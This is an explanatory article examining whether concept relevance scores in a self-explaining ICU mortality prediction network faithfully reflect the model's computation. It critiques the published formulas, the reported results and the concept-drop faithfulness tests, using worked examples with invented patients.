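# Do concept relevance scores show what a mortality model uses? Testing the faithfulness of clinical explanations

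## What is a concept relevance score, and what would make it faithful?

A concept relevance score is a number that a prediction model gives to a named clinical concept, such as kidney failure, to express how much weight that concept has in a particular prediction. Some models that predict death in intensive care display a handful of concepts next to the probability that a patient will die, with an estimate of how strongly each concept is present in the patient and a relevance score for each. A doctor can then read the prediction in terms of failing organs instead of just a percentage. That reading is only safe if the scores match what the model computes, a property that researchers call faithfulness. People easily confuse faithfulness with the accuracy of the prediction, or with whether the explanation makes medical sense.

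### What the model reads and what it predicts

Monitors in an intensive care unit (ICU) log heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, and the laboratory sends back blood results several times a day. A mortality model takes these in as time series, usually in hourly steps, together with static facts such as age, admission diagnosis and chronic illnesses. The network in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Kumar, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses 24 static variables and 87 hourly ones. At each point in the stay, it outputs the probability that the patient will die within the next 24 hours.

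The training data often come from one of two public collections. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, document 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people at a single Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe the eICU database, which covers many hospitals across the United States. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, report that eICU contains 200,859 stays in 208 hospitals. They also warn that routine hospital data are sporadic and noisy, and reflect the processes that generated them. A blood test appears in the record because somebody decided to order it, often out of worry, so the record reflects what the staff thought as well as how the patient was doing.

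Two measures usually summarize how well a model of this kind predicts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as the alarm threshold drops and the model catches a larger share of the deaths. Random guessing scores roughly the death rate in the data, so the baseline is very low when few patients die.

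Kumar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.923 and an AUPRC of 0.224. A model can have a high AUROC and a low AUPRC when deaths are rare. For example, suppose that 25 of 1,000 patient-hours precede a death within the day. A model that catches 20 of those 25 and raises false alarms on a tenth of the other 975 ranks patients well, but only 17% of its roughly 118 alarms are right. Kumar and colleagues attribute their low AUPRC to the rarity of death, since 8.9% of their 22,944 admissions ended with the patient dying in hospital. The baseline, meaning the AUPRC expected from random ranking, is probably lower than 0.089, because their model predicts death within a day and most hours of a long stay fall outside the last day even for patients who die. If the model was scored hour by hour, and the patients who died stayed about as long as the median of 84 hours, the baseline would be about 0.025,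 which makes 0.224 a considerably better result.

Many machine learning papers use AUPRC in preference to AUROC when the event is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found no general basis for this. Correcting the order of two patients with adjacent scores raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. Whether that is desirable depends on what the hospital wants the model for. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, recommend AUROC along with a check that predicted probabilities match observed death rates and a measure of clinical usefulness. AUROC and AUPRC only compare predictions with outcomes, so a model could do well on both even if the relevance scores it displayed were random.

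### Organ failure as a unit of explanation

An explanation in raw variables would give each of the 111 inputs its own weight. Kumar and colleagues object that clinicians struggle to find a reason in such a list, and that the weights can swing with small amounts of noise. They instead explain their predictions using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a bedside score that ICU staff already know. SOFA gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, with more points for worse function. The table applies the thresholds from *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019) to an invented patient, a 70-year-old woman on her third day in intensive care.

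| Organ system | What SOFA looks at | Her reading | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood, divided by the oxygen fraction she breathes | 250 mmHg | 2 |
| Nervous system | Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness | 14 | 1 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure, and drugs to raise it | 78 mmHg, no drugs | 0 |
| Liver | Bilirubin | 0.8 mg/dl | 0 |
| Clotting | Platelets | 210,000 per microlitre | 0 |
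| Kidneys | Creatinine or urine output | 4.1 mg/dl creatinine | 3 |

SOFA came out of a consensus meeting in 1994. According to Lambden and colleagues, its designers intended it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, though they accepted that any such score would correlate with mortality. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, kept the six organ systems but changed the thresholds and some of the variables. On first-day data from ICUs in nine countries, SOFA-2 ranked patients by risk of death with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for the original score.

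Concepts are easier to read than raw variables, but each concept's name is an interpretation of the variables behind it. SOFA uses bilirubin as its measure of liver function, but Kumar and colleagues point out that bilirubin can also rise because of red blood cell breakdown or gallbladder problems.

### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Relevance scores in this sense go back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They began with about the most readable model there is, a weighted sum of the inputs. Then they let the weights vary with the input, so that a neural network computes a fresh set of weights for every case. Finally they replaced the raw inputs with a small number of concepts. Applied to intensive care, this gives

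score = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₆c₆

where c is the concept value (how badly the model estimates that an organ is failing) and α is the relevance score for that organ, in this patient, at this hour. The product αc is the concept's contribution. A last step converts the total into a probability. Because the model needs the αs and cs to reach its prediction at all, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it self-explaining. They add a caveat that matters a great deal. If nothing restrains the weights, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, since the αs can jump about from one patient to the next. They therefore penalise such jumps during training.

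The alternative is post-hoc attribution, which takes a finished model and works out afterwards how much each input mattered.

- SHAP divides the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction among the inputs. Each input receives the average of what it adds when it joins every possible subset of the others.
- LIME makes many altered copies of the record, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.
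- Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference record to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way.

Attention is somewhere in between. It is a set of weights inside some networks that controls how much each hour or variable contributes to the next layer, and people often interpret those weights as an explanation.

All the post-hoc methods depend on choices that the user rarely sees. To measure what creatinine adds to a prediction, SHAP has to replace the patient's creatinine value, for example with an average or with a value that fits the patient's other results, and creatinine's score depends on which replacement is used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation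 between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues also object that when a post-hoc explanation looks wrong, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the model or the explainer. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that a built-in explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other. They give the example of attention, which researchers took to be interpretable by design before later work cast doubt on that. Their paper is about language processing, but the argument applies here too.

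### Faithful, plausible, or only one of the two

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, which for a mortality model means the computation that produced its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties plausibility to the user's knowledge and biases, so a kidney specialist and a heart specialist might disagree about whether the same explanation is convincing.

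A hypothetical model puts the risk that the woman in the table will die within a day at 30%. We can see everything inside this model, and nearly all of the 30% comes from how often staff have ordered blood tests since midnight. Changing her creatinine in the record from 4.1 to a healthy 0.9 leaves the risk at 30%. Any doctor on the ward would accept an explanation that ranked kidney failure first and the lungs second, but that explanation would be wrong about the model. An accurate explanation would give nearly all the weight to the frequency of blood tests, even though this looks absurd because blood tests don't kill people.

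The first explanation is more dangerous because a doctor who was already worried about the kidneys takes the model for an independent second opinion, when it only reflects the concern of the colleagues who ordered the tests. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) lists wrong treatment plans and harm to patients as likely results when doctors accept unfaithful explanations without checking them.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a well-known real example of the second kind. A model by Caruana and colleagues predicts death from pneumonia by summing readable terms, and a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. This looks like a mistake to a doctor, but the displayed term is the one the model uses in its sum.

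Kumar and colleagues define explainability as producing explanations that clinicians generally accept as understandable, useful and plausible. The false explanation of the invented patient meets that definition, and the true one does not. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

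What should the test be, then? There is no agreed one. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests that people use:

1. Two models that always make the same predictions work in the same way, so they should get the same explanations.
2. A model treats similar cases similarly, so similar patients with similar predictions should get similar explanations.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

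Tests that delete the top-scored items and check how the prediction changes depend on the third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. None of the three assumptions is obviously true of a neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail in some cases, because it is an approximation and loses information. Here, six relevance scores have to summarize a computation over 111 variables and many hours. They therefore ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, since an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or group of patients but not for another. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxy measures support different conclusions.

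### Three meanings of "the model used kidney failure"

The sentence causes trouble partly because it can make three different claims. To separate them, suppose a self-explaining model is applied to the same woman. Each concept value c is her SOFA points for that organ system divided by four, and the relevance scores α are made up for this example. Each organ system contributes α × c. Her kidneys contribute 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, her lungs 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and her nervous system 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The others contribute nothing, so the total is 0.90.

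On the narrowest reading, the sentence means that the last layer multiplied the number labelled "kidney" by 0.8 and added the result. This is true by construction, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

A broader reading is that the output depends on kidney failure through the whole network. Here the arithmetic of the last layer is no longer enough, because the network computes every α and every c from the same record. Suppose that her kidney results return to normal and the kidney value drops to zero. From the last layer alone one would expect the score to fall by 0.60, to 0.30. But the new results also pass through the part of the network that sets the relevance scores, and say that this raises the α for her lungs from 0.5 to 0.9. The lungs now contribute 0.45, the total is 0.50, and the real fall is 0.40. For a small change in the record, the change in the score is

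Σ α·(change in c) + Σ c·(change in α)

and the relevance scores on display account only for the first sum. The penalty that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add in training is there to keep the second one small. There is a worse possibility too. The number labelled "kidney" might itself owe more to the frequency of blood tests than to the kidneys, and then the narrow claim would hold while the broad one was mostly false.

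The third reading is that kidney failure caused the patient's death, or will cause it. Doctors care most about this reading, and it is easy to adopt without noticing. Kumar and colleagues write that relevance scores can offer insight into the question "why did the patient die?", but the model also computes a full set of scores for every patient who survives. Sarpong and Commey make the same distinction for attribution methods, most of which measure associations and support causal claims only under assumptions that few studies state.

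In the asthma case, pneumonia patients with asthma survived more often because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The lower predicted risk was correct under usual care, but using it as a reason to send an asthmatic patient home could be fatal. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the error to the question users were asking. They wanted to know what would happen if they changed the treatment, which a purely predictive model does not estimate.

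Faithfulness tests address only the first two readings. They change the record, or the numbers inside the network, and measure the effect on the output. They don't change the patient's treatment, so they can't show whether dialysis would save the woman. To find that out, her doctors need evidence from patients who had dialysis and comparable patients who didn't.

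## How does the ICU mortality model produce its relevance scores?

The ICU mortality model contains two networks that take the same patient record as input. One produces the concept values c by forecasting how badly each of the six organ systems will fail over the next 24 hours. The other produces the relevance scores α. The model combines the two in the weighted sum described in the previous section. Kumar and colleagues presented this design in August 2022 at ACM-BCB, a conference on computing in biology and medicine, and that year at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They presented another version at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The published descriptions are inconsistent in several places, and some of the inconsistencies affect what a relevance score means.

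### From the hospital record to organ forecasts

The data come from MIMIC-IV, the Boston collection. Kumar and colleagues kept adults whose ICU stay lasted more than 48 hours, and only the first admission of anyone who had several. That left 22,944 admissions from 2008 to 2019, including 2,043 deaths in hospital. The median age was 67. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the data, used 15% to decide when to stop training and tested it on the last 15%, which would be about 3,440 admissions and 300 deaths.

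The model needs a target for every hour of every stay, and a seminar talk by Kumar (2022), *Explaining Deep Learning Predictions in Healthcare using Clinical Concepts*, describes how these targets are set. An hour is positive if the patient dies in the ICU within the next 24 hours. If a patient dies at hour 80, for example, the hours are negative until about hour 55 and positive after that. Each organ system's target is its worst SOFA score in the same 24 hours, rescaled from 0–4 to 0–1. For simplicity, the previous section used the invented patient's current scores as her concept values. In the real model, a kidney value of 0.75 is a forecast that her worst kidney score over the next 24 hours will be 3.

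Because of the 48-hour rule, nobody in the cohort dies in the ICU before hour 48, so every hour of the first day has a negative label. A network that follows the stay from admission can learn that the first day is always safe. That isn't true in real intensive care, where a doctor at hour 10 doesn't know whether the patient will still be there at hour 48.

Most cells in an hourly table of 87 variables are empty, because clinicians don't measure variables such as bilirubin every hour. The model fills the gaps with BRITS, a network that reads the series forwards and backwards and estimates each missing value from what came before and after it, leaving real measurements unchanged. The backward reading could be a problem if BRITS works on the complete stay, because its estimate of creatinine at hour 30 would then depend partly on a blood test from hour 36, and so would the relevance scores for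 hour 30. Cutting off the record at the hour of prediction would prevent this, but Kumar and colleagues don't describe doing so.

The later layers receive the completed table without any marker of which values were measured. The model therefore has no direct count of how often staff ordered blood tests, unlike the hypothetical model in the previous section. It might still get some of this information indirectly, for example if the estimated values are smoother than the measured ones.

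The next component is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with three layers of 128 units, which carries a running summary of the stay from one hour to the next. The model joins the LSTM's output to the 24 static variables, such as age and admission diagnosis. The paper's equation for this step omits the LSTM output, but the text and the diagram both include it. The concept network passes this combined representation through layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and ends in a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its six outputs are the concept values.

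### The relevance network and the training loss

The relevance network has the same input and layer sizes as the concept network, but its own weights. It also ends in a sigmoid for each organ, so every α lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. All six can be close to 1 at once, and an α of 0.8 doesn't mean the organ accounts for 80% of the prediction. An α also can't be negative, so a failing organ can only add to the predicted risk.

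Kumar and colleagues train all the parts together, by minimizing

L = 1 × L_mort + 10 × L_aux + 0.001 × L_impute

L_mort is the cross-entropy between the predicted probability of death and the actual outcome, which is large when the model gives a low probability of death to a patient who dies. L_aux is the squared error of the organ forecasts. L_impute is the absolute error of BRITS on measured values. Kumar and colleagues gave L_impute a tiny weight because frequently measured variables dominate it, and they feared that it would otherwise outweigh the other two losses.

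Suppose the model forecasts a kidney value of 0.75 for the woman from the previous section at a single hour, and her kidneys worsen to the full 4 points, which is 1 on the rescaled range. The squared error is 0.0625, and the weight of 10 makes it 0.625. With a predicted risk of death of 2.4%, the mortality term is about 0.02 if she lives and 3.7 if she dies. The organ forecasts therefore have more influence on training in most hours, but the few hours before a death strongly affect the whole model.

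Without the SOFA targets, the model could halve a concept value and double its relevance score α without changing the prediction, so the size of α would mean very little. Even with these targets, no term in the loss compares α with a correct answer, because nobody has correct relevance scores to train on. Training sets the αs to whatever values help predict death, given the organ forecasts. The relevance network takes the whole record as input, so something like the patient's age can also change the prediction through α without changing any organ forecast.

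### A formula that cannot give a low risk

The last step in the paper is

probability of death = σ(α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α₆c₆)

This can't be the whole formula. Every α and every c lies between 0 and 1, so the six products add up to a total between 0 and 6, which the sigmoid converts to a risk between 0.5 and 0.998. A patient with six healthy organs would have a predicted risk of 50% of dying within the day, and everyone else's would be higher. Training could push the totals towards 0 for patients who recover, but it could never bring their predicted risk below 50%.

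The simplest repair is an offset b, a constant that sets the risk when no organ is failing:

probability of death = σ(b + α₁c₁ + … + α₆c₆)

With b = −4.6, a patient without organ failure has a risk of 1%. The invented woman, whose contributions add up to 0.90, has a risk of 2.4%, compared with 71% under the printed formula. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start with a linear model that has such an offset but say they omit it from their notation, so the ICU paper may have omitted it from its notation too. This is a guess, and the final layer could also contain a scaling factor or something else.

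Two other versions of the formula don't help. *Explaining Longitudinal Clinical Outcomes using Domain-Knowledge driven Intermediate Concepts*, the 2023 workshop poster by Kumar, Kannampallil and colleagues, puts the sigmoid inside the sum, so the model applies it to each organ separately and then adds the results. With values in the same range, each term lies between 0.5 and 0.73, and six of them add up to between 3 and 4.4, which isn't a probability. Kumar's seminar slides have an unspecified function f in the same position.

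The reported AUROC and AUPRC can't show which formula the model used, because they depend only on how the model ranks patients, and adding a constant inside the sigmoid doesn't change the ranking. Comparing predicted risks with observed death rates would reveal a 50% floor on the predictions, but the 2022 paper doesn't include that comparison. The code should show which formula was used, and Kumar's CV links to a public repository for both papers.

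The offset affects any measure of importance in percentage points. Removing the kidney contribution of 0.60 lowers the woman's risk by about 14 points under the printed formula and by about 1 point with the offset above. The 2023 poster tests the relevance scores by removing concepts and measuring the fall in predicted probability, so its results depend on the offset, which the publications leave unclear.

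### Accuracy with and without the explanation

Kumar and colleagues tested whether adding the explanation reduces accuracy. They built a baseline with the same BRITS and LSTM layers but no concepts or relevance scores. Instead, ordinary layers output a probability of death directly. They conclude that adding the explanation does not affect performance. However, the paper gives two sets of results, one in the text and one in a figure.

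| Where | AUROC, with explanation | AUROC, baseline | AUPRC, with explanation | AUPRC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| Figure | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.348 | 0.406 |

The AUROC values look as if somebody swapped the two models in either the text or the figure, but a swap wouldn't explain the AUPRC values. Both AUPRC values in the figure are far above the 95% confidence intervals in the text, which are 0.205 to 0.247 for the model with the explanation and 0.198 to 0.237 for the baseline. The figure may come from a different training run, or from scoring each patient once instead of every hour.

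The paper doesn't establish whether adding the explanation improves or worsens the model's performance. If the text is right, the explanation doesn't measurably reduce performance. If the figure is right, it lowers AUPRC by 0.058, about a seventh of the baseline's value. If the figure's values are right but its labels are swapped, the explanation raises AUPRC by the same amount.

The statistical tests in the text found no clear difference between the two models (p = 0.676 for AUROC and p = 0.823 for AUPRC), but this doesn't show that they perform equally well. Showing that would require deciding beforehand how large a loss is acceptable and then ruling out anything larger. I would put little weight on the claim until someone reruns the comparison.

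People often prefer post-hoc methods because they fear that a model with built-in explanations will predict less accurately. Kumar and colleagues offer their result as a reason to think that hospitals can have both accurate predictions and built-in explanations. The result is not direct evidence about whether those explanations are faithful.

### The patient who died at 80 hours

Kumar and colleagues mainly illustrate the relevance scores with a single patient who died 80 hours after entering intensive care. For every hour, a chart shows the actual and predicted worst score for each organ system, with darker shading where α is higher. The liver has the highest relevance score until about hour 20, and then the kidneys do. As the predicted risk of death climbs, the relevance scores for the lungs, nervous system, liver and kidneys all rise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that clinicians could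 use such a chart to follow a patient's condition and to look for possible reasons for a death.

I am doubtful about the dark shading for the liver in the first 20 hours. All hours that early have negative labels in the training data, so the mortality loss can only push their total score down. The loss acts on an α through the product αc, so a high α raises the loss when c is large but has little effect on it when c is close to zero. An organ that is working well can therefore have a high relevance score and contribute almost nothing to the prediction. A liver with α = 0.9 and c = 0.02 contributes 0.018, while kidneys with α = 0.3 and c = 0.75 contribute 0.225, over twelve times as much. Whether that happened to this patient depends on the liver forecast in those hours. In such a case, a clinician who looks only at the shading would rank the two organs in the wrong order, even though the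 model displays its αs correctly.

The later part of the chart is less informative than it looks, because four of the six organ systems gain weight as death approaches, and one would expect that in many dying patients whatever the model was doing. On the 2023 poster, Kumar and colleagues name the lungs, circulation and liver as the organs that gain weight when the predicted risk rises. If the poster describes the same patient, then a new version of the model replaced the nervous system and kidneys with the circulation among the organs that gain weight, but the difference is unremarkable if the patient is a different one.

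The paper has better evidence for the concept values than for the relevance scores. Kumar and colleagues plot the organ forecasts against the actual SOFA scores, report that they agree fairly well for all six organ systems, and conclude that the explanations rest on expert knowledge. This agreement supports c, but a model could forecast kidney failure perfectly and still have an arbitrary α for the kidneys.

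The paper's definition of explainability includes plausibility to clinicians, and its discussion of SOFA's limits states the goal of finding out whether plausible explanations are possible. Michelson, a co-author, lists the same paper under the title *Self-explaining Neural Network with Plausible Explanations*. The patient's chart is reasonable evidence that such explanations are possible, but weak evidence that the αs are faithful, because it doesn't compare them with the effect of changing an organ value.

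### What a self-explaining network has to satisfy

The ICU model takes its basic design from the self-explaining neural network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but their definition asks for more than a weighted sum of concepts. In the notation used here (they write h for c and θ for α), a self-explaining model has the form

f(x) = g(α₁(x)c₁(x), …, αₖ(x)cₖ(x))

where x is the input, k is the number of concepts and g combines the contributions. It must meet five conditions, which they label P1 to P5:

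- **P1:** g is monotone and completely additively separable, so each contribution has its own separate effect on the result.
- **P2:** Raising a contribution never lowers the result.
- **P3:** The relevance scores are stable relative to the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is a neighbourhood, and a constant L, such that ‖α(x) − α(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖c(x) − c(x₀)‖ for every x in it.
- **P4:** The concepts are an interpretable representation of the input.
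- **P5:** The number of concepts is small.

The ICU model does well on most of these criteria. It adds up the concepts' contributions, at least before the sigmoid, and it has only six concepts, with names that ICU staff use every day. SOFA scores are a real improvement on the original network, where the model could learn its own concepts and users had to guess their meaning from examples. The original does, however, allow negative relevance scores, so a concept can count against a prediction. In one example, a concept made up mostly of stylized 2s counts against the model's classification of another handwritten digit.

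The two models differ on P3. Taken literally, P3 requires two neighbouring records with the same concept values to have identical relevance scores, because the right-hand side is then zero. Under this condition, a slightly faster heartbeat could change the prediction only by changing an organ forecast. The ICU model's relevance network has no such restriction, so the faster heartbeat can change the αs without changing any of the six forecasts.

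Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola encourage P3 with the training penalty mentioned earlier. They want α to behave like the coefficients of an ordinary linear model, at least for small changes around the current input. If the αs really were constants, the chain rule would give the gradient of the prediction as ∇f = αᵀJ, where J is the table of how strongly each concept value responds to each input. So they penalize the gap between the two sides:

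penalty = ‖∇f(x) − α(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

For a plain sum of contributions, the product rule shows what this gap consists of. The full gradient is

∇f = Σ αᵢ∇cᵢ + Σ cᵢ∇αᵢ

The first sum is αᵀJ, so the penalty is the size of the second sum. For small changes, the second sum describes the same effect that made the woman's score fall by less than expected in the previous section.

The penalty applies only to small changes in the record, and a kidney's complete recovery is a large change. It can also miss shifts in two αs, because they can cancel each other in the sum. Each shift is multiplied by its concept value, c, so the penalty barely constrains the α of an organ whose c is close to zero. It therefore might not have prevented misleading liver shading either.

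Even so, the penalty made explanations steadier in the original experiments. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that a network trained on handwritten digits without it gave highly variable and sometimes contradictory explanations when they slightly altered the same image. The penalty also made explanations more consistent for two people in a dataset of criminal reoffending risk who differed only in recorded race. Accuracy on the digits fell slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting they used. On some other datasets, a moderate penalty improved accuracy.

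The published loss of the ICU model has no such penalty. Its three terms cover deaths, organ scores and missing values. Kumar and colleagues also limit overfitting by mildly favouring small network weights and randomly switching off half the units during training, but neither method ties changes in α to changes in c. They argue that concepts are more stable than raw variables when the data are noisy. This is reasonable to expect of the organ forecasts, which are trained to match SOFA scores, but the relevance scores have neither targets nor a penalty to keep them stable.

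This doesn't prove that the αs in the ICU model are unstable, because the evidence that they might be comes from digits and small tables, and hourly hospital data could behave differently. Anyone with the trained model could check this by comparing Σ cᵢ∇αᵢ with Σ αᵢ∇cᵢ for real patients. If the first sum is small, the displayed scores are a good guide to how the prediction responds to small changes in the record, but if it is as large as the second, they are not, even though the model multiplies by exactly those scores. The 2022 paper doesn't report this comparison or any other test of stability.

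## Does dropping a concept show that its score is right?

To support their relevance scores, Kumar and colleagues drop one concept at a time, record how far the predicted probability of death falls, and check whether the falls correlate with the scores. Intuitively, if kidney failure matters to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction a lot. But in a model that adds up its concepts, the formula in the last layer already determines how far the prediction will fall, so part of the result is known in advance.

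### The test in 2018 and 2023

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this test on the original self-explaining network. Since nobody knows the "true" importance of a feature, they compare the relevance scores with a stand-in, the drop in the probability of the predicted class once the feature is gone. A poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gives the measure as a formula, which in the notation used here is

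faithfulness = corr(αᵢ, f(x) − f(x without feature i))

A value of 1 means the drops rise in a straight line with the scores, and 0 means there is no linear relation. A value below 0 means features with higher scores tend to cause smaller drops.

They ran the test in two settings. On four small public datasets (ionosphere, heart, diabetes and abalone), they treated each input as its own concept and compared their network's scores with those from SHAP and LIME. On handwritten digits, they tested concepts that the network had learned. They plot the correlations for both settings but don't print the values. They also argue that the test is more reliable for their network than for others. To remove part of an image from an ordinary network's input, a researcher has to paint over it with black or an average colour, but in a self-explaining network they can set the feature's coefficient to zero.

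In their 2023 poster, Kumar and colleagues apply the test to the ICU model and conclude that the relevance scores are "indicative of true importance". The poster's text doesn't give a correlation coefficient, explain how they dropped a concept, or say whether they calculated one correlation for each patient or a single one across all patients. The 2022 paper doesn't include the test.

### Contributions pass whatever the model has learned

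The obvious way to drop concept j is to set its α to zero. Setting its c to zero has the same effect, because only the product of the two enters the sum. If s is the patient's score before the sigmoid, including any offset, dropping the concept lowers it by exactly αⱼcⱼ. The fall in predicted risk is therefore

fallⱼ = σ(s) − σ(s − αⱼcⱼ)

All six organs of a patient share the same s, and the sigmoid always rises, so a larger contribution produces a larger fall. If the test ranks the organs by contribution, their order must match the order of the falls. This holds for every patient and for any values of α and c, including those from an untrained network with random weights. It also holds for the version of the formula on the 2023 poster, where the sigmoid is inside the sum, because the fall is then σ(αⱼcⱼ) − 0.5, which also rises with the contribution.

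*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out a similar circularity in occlusion, a post-hoc method that scores each input by setting it to zero and measuring the change in output. Occlusion always passes a test that removes one input at a time, because the score and the test are the same calculation. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats concept importance as an attribution problem and gives theoretical guarantees about which scores are optimal. These guarantees help in choosing a scoring method, but if a proof guarantees a good test result, that result is not evidence of what a particular model has learned.

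For contributions, the test only checks for software errors. If a displayed contribution doesn't match the fall after dropping the concept, the display may be showing the wrong hour or the wrong organ. The test confirms only the narrowest of the three meanings of "the model used kidney failure", the arithmetic of the last layer, because it holds every other α and c fixed.

The published versions of the test don't use contributions, however. They correlate the falls with α alone, and α can fail.

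### Weights and contributions

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. Each dollar in the second investment adds far more to the final capital. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The weights 1.05 and 10 correctly describe the effect of an extra dollar, but not how much each investment contributed to the total.

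Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found the same distinction in a more complicated setting. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos, and used the equations to derive reference answers for several kinds of explanation. Sensitivity methods measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change, while attribution methods measure how much each input adds. Because these are different quantities, there is no single "true" explanation that both kinds of method approximate.

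In the ICU model, α is a concept's contribution per unit of c, and αc is its total contribution. Dropping the concept removes αc. Correlating α with the resulting falls therefore compares two different quantities, and how well they agree depends largely on c, which the comparison leaves out.

In the 2018 experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola rescaled the inputs of the small datasets so that each input had an average of zero. Suppose the network gives blood sugar a weight of 0.8 for a patient whose blood sugar is 1.5 standard deviations below average. The contribution is −1.2, so removing blood sugar raises the score. The formula on their poster treats the high weight as a prediction of a large fall, so the network is rated less faithful even though it follows its own formula exactly. SHAP scores are already contributions and don't have this problem, so the 2018 comparison was, if anything,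 unfair to the self-explaining network.

### A patient whose liver scores highest

The following invented patient is a man in shock, with failing lungs and kidneys and a nearly healthy liver. An offset of −2 puts his risk near 50%, so that falls in risk are easy to see.

| Organ system | Concept value c | Relevance score α | Contribution αc | Fall in risk when dropped (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
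| Lungs | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 16.5 |
| Circulation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 19.3 |
| Nervous system | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 3.7 |
| Liver | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 1.2 |
| Clotting | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 1.9 |
| Kidneys | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.350 | 8.7 |

The contributions add up to about 2.10, so the score is 0.10 and the risk is 52%. The liver has the highest relevance score and the smallest fall. The circulation has the largest fall but only the third-highest relevance score.

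Across the six organs, the Pearson correlation between α and the falls is 0.43. The rank correlation, which compares just the two orderings, is only 0.09. The contributions necessarily have a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the falls.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the liver. For the other five organs, the Pearson correlation is 0.86 and the rank correlation is 0.90. One healthy organ with a high α is therefore enough to make the overall correlation poor. The real patient in the 2022 paper, whose liver had the highest relevance score at first, may be an example.

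Conversely, a good result can come from the concept values and not the relevance scores. If all six organs had c = 0.5, the falls would be in exactly the same order as the αs. In the table, the concept values alone have a correlation of 0.98 with the falls. Ranking the organs by forecast SOFA score, without the relevance network, would predict the results of this test far better than using the relevance scores.

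If Kumar and colleagues found a high correlation for α, it would mean that α is a reasonable shortcut for the contribution, and that a doctor who looks only at the shading on the chart will usually put the organs in about the right order. That is useful to know about a display, but it is far from showing that the αs capture "true importance". A low correlation wouldn't show that the displayed αs were false either, since every α in the invented patient is exactly the number that the model used.

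### Where the sigmoid flattens

The size of a fall also depends on the patient's overall predicted risk, p. For a small contribution, the fall is about p(1 − p) times the contribution. At a risk of 50%, this factor is 0.25. At 2% or 98%, it is about 0.02, so the same contribution produces a fall less than a tenth as large.

With the offset of −2, a patient with the maximum contribution of 1 from each of the six organs has a risk of 98.2%. Dropping any single organ lowers the risk by 2.9 points, but dropping all six lowers it by 86 points, to 12%. Removing one organ at a time hides its effect when the other five are enough to keep the risk high, so a reader who saw only the six small falls could wrongly conclude that no organ mattered much.

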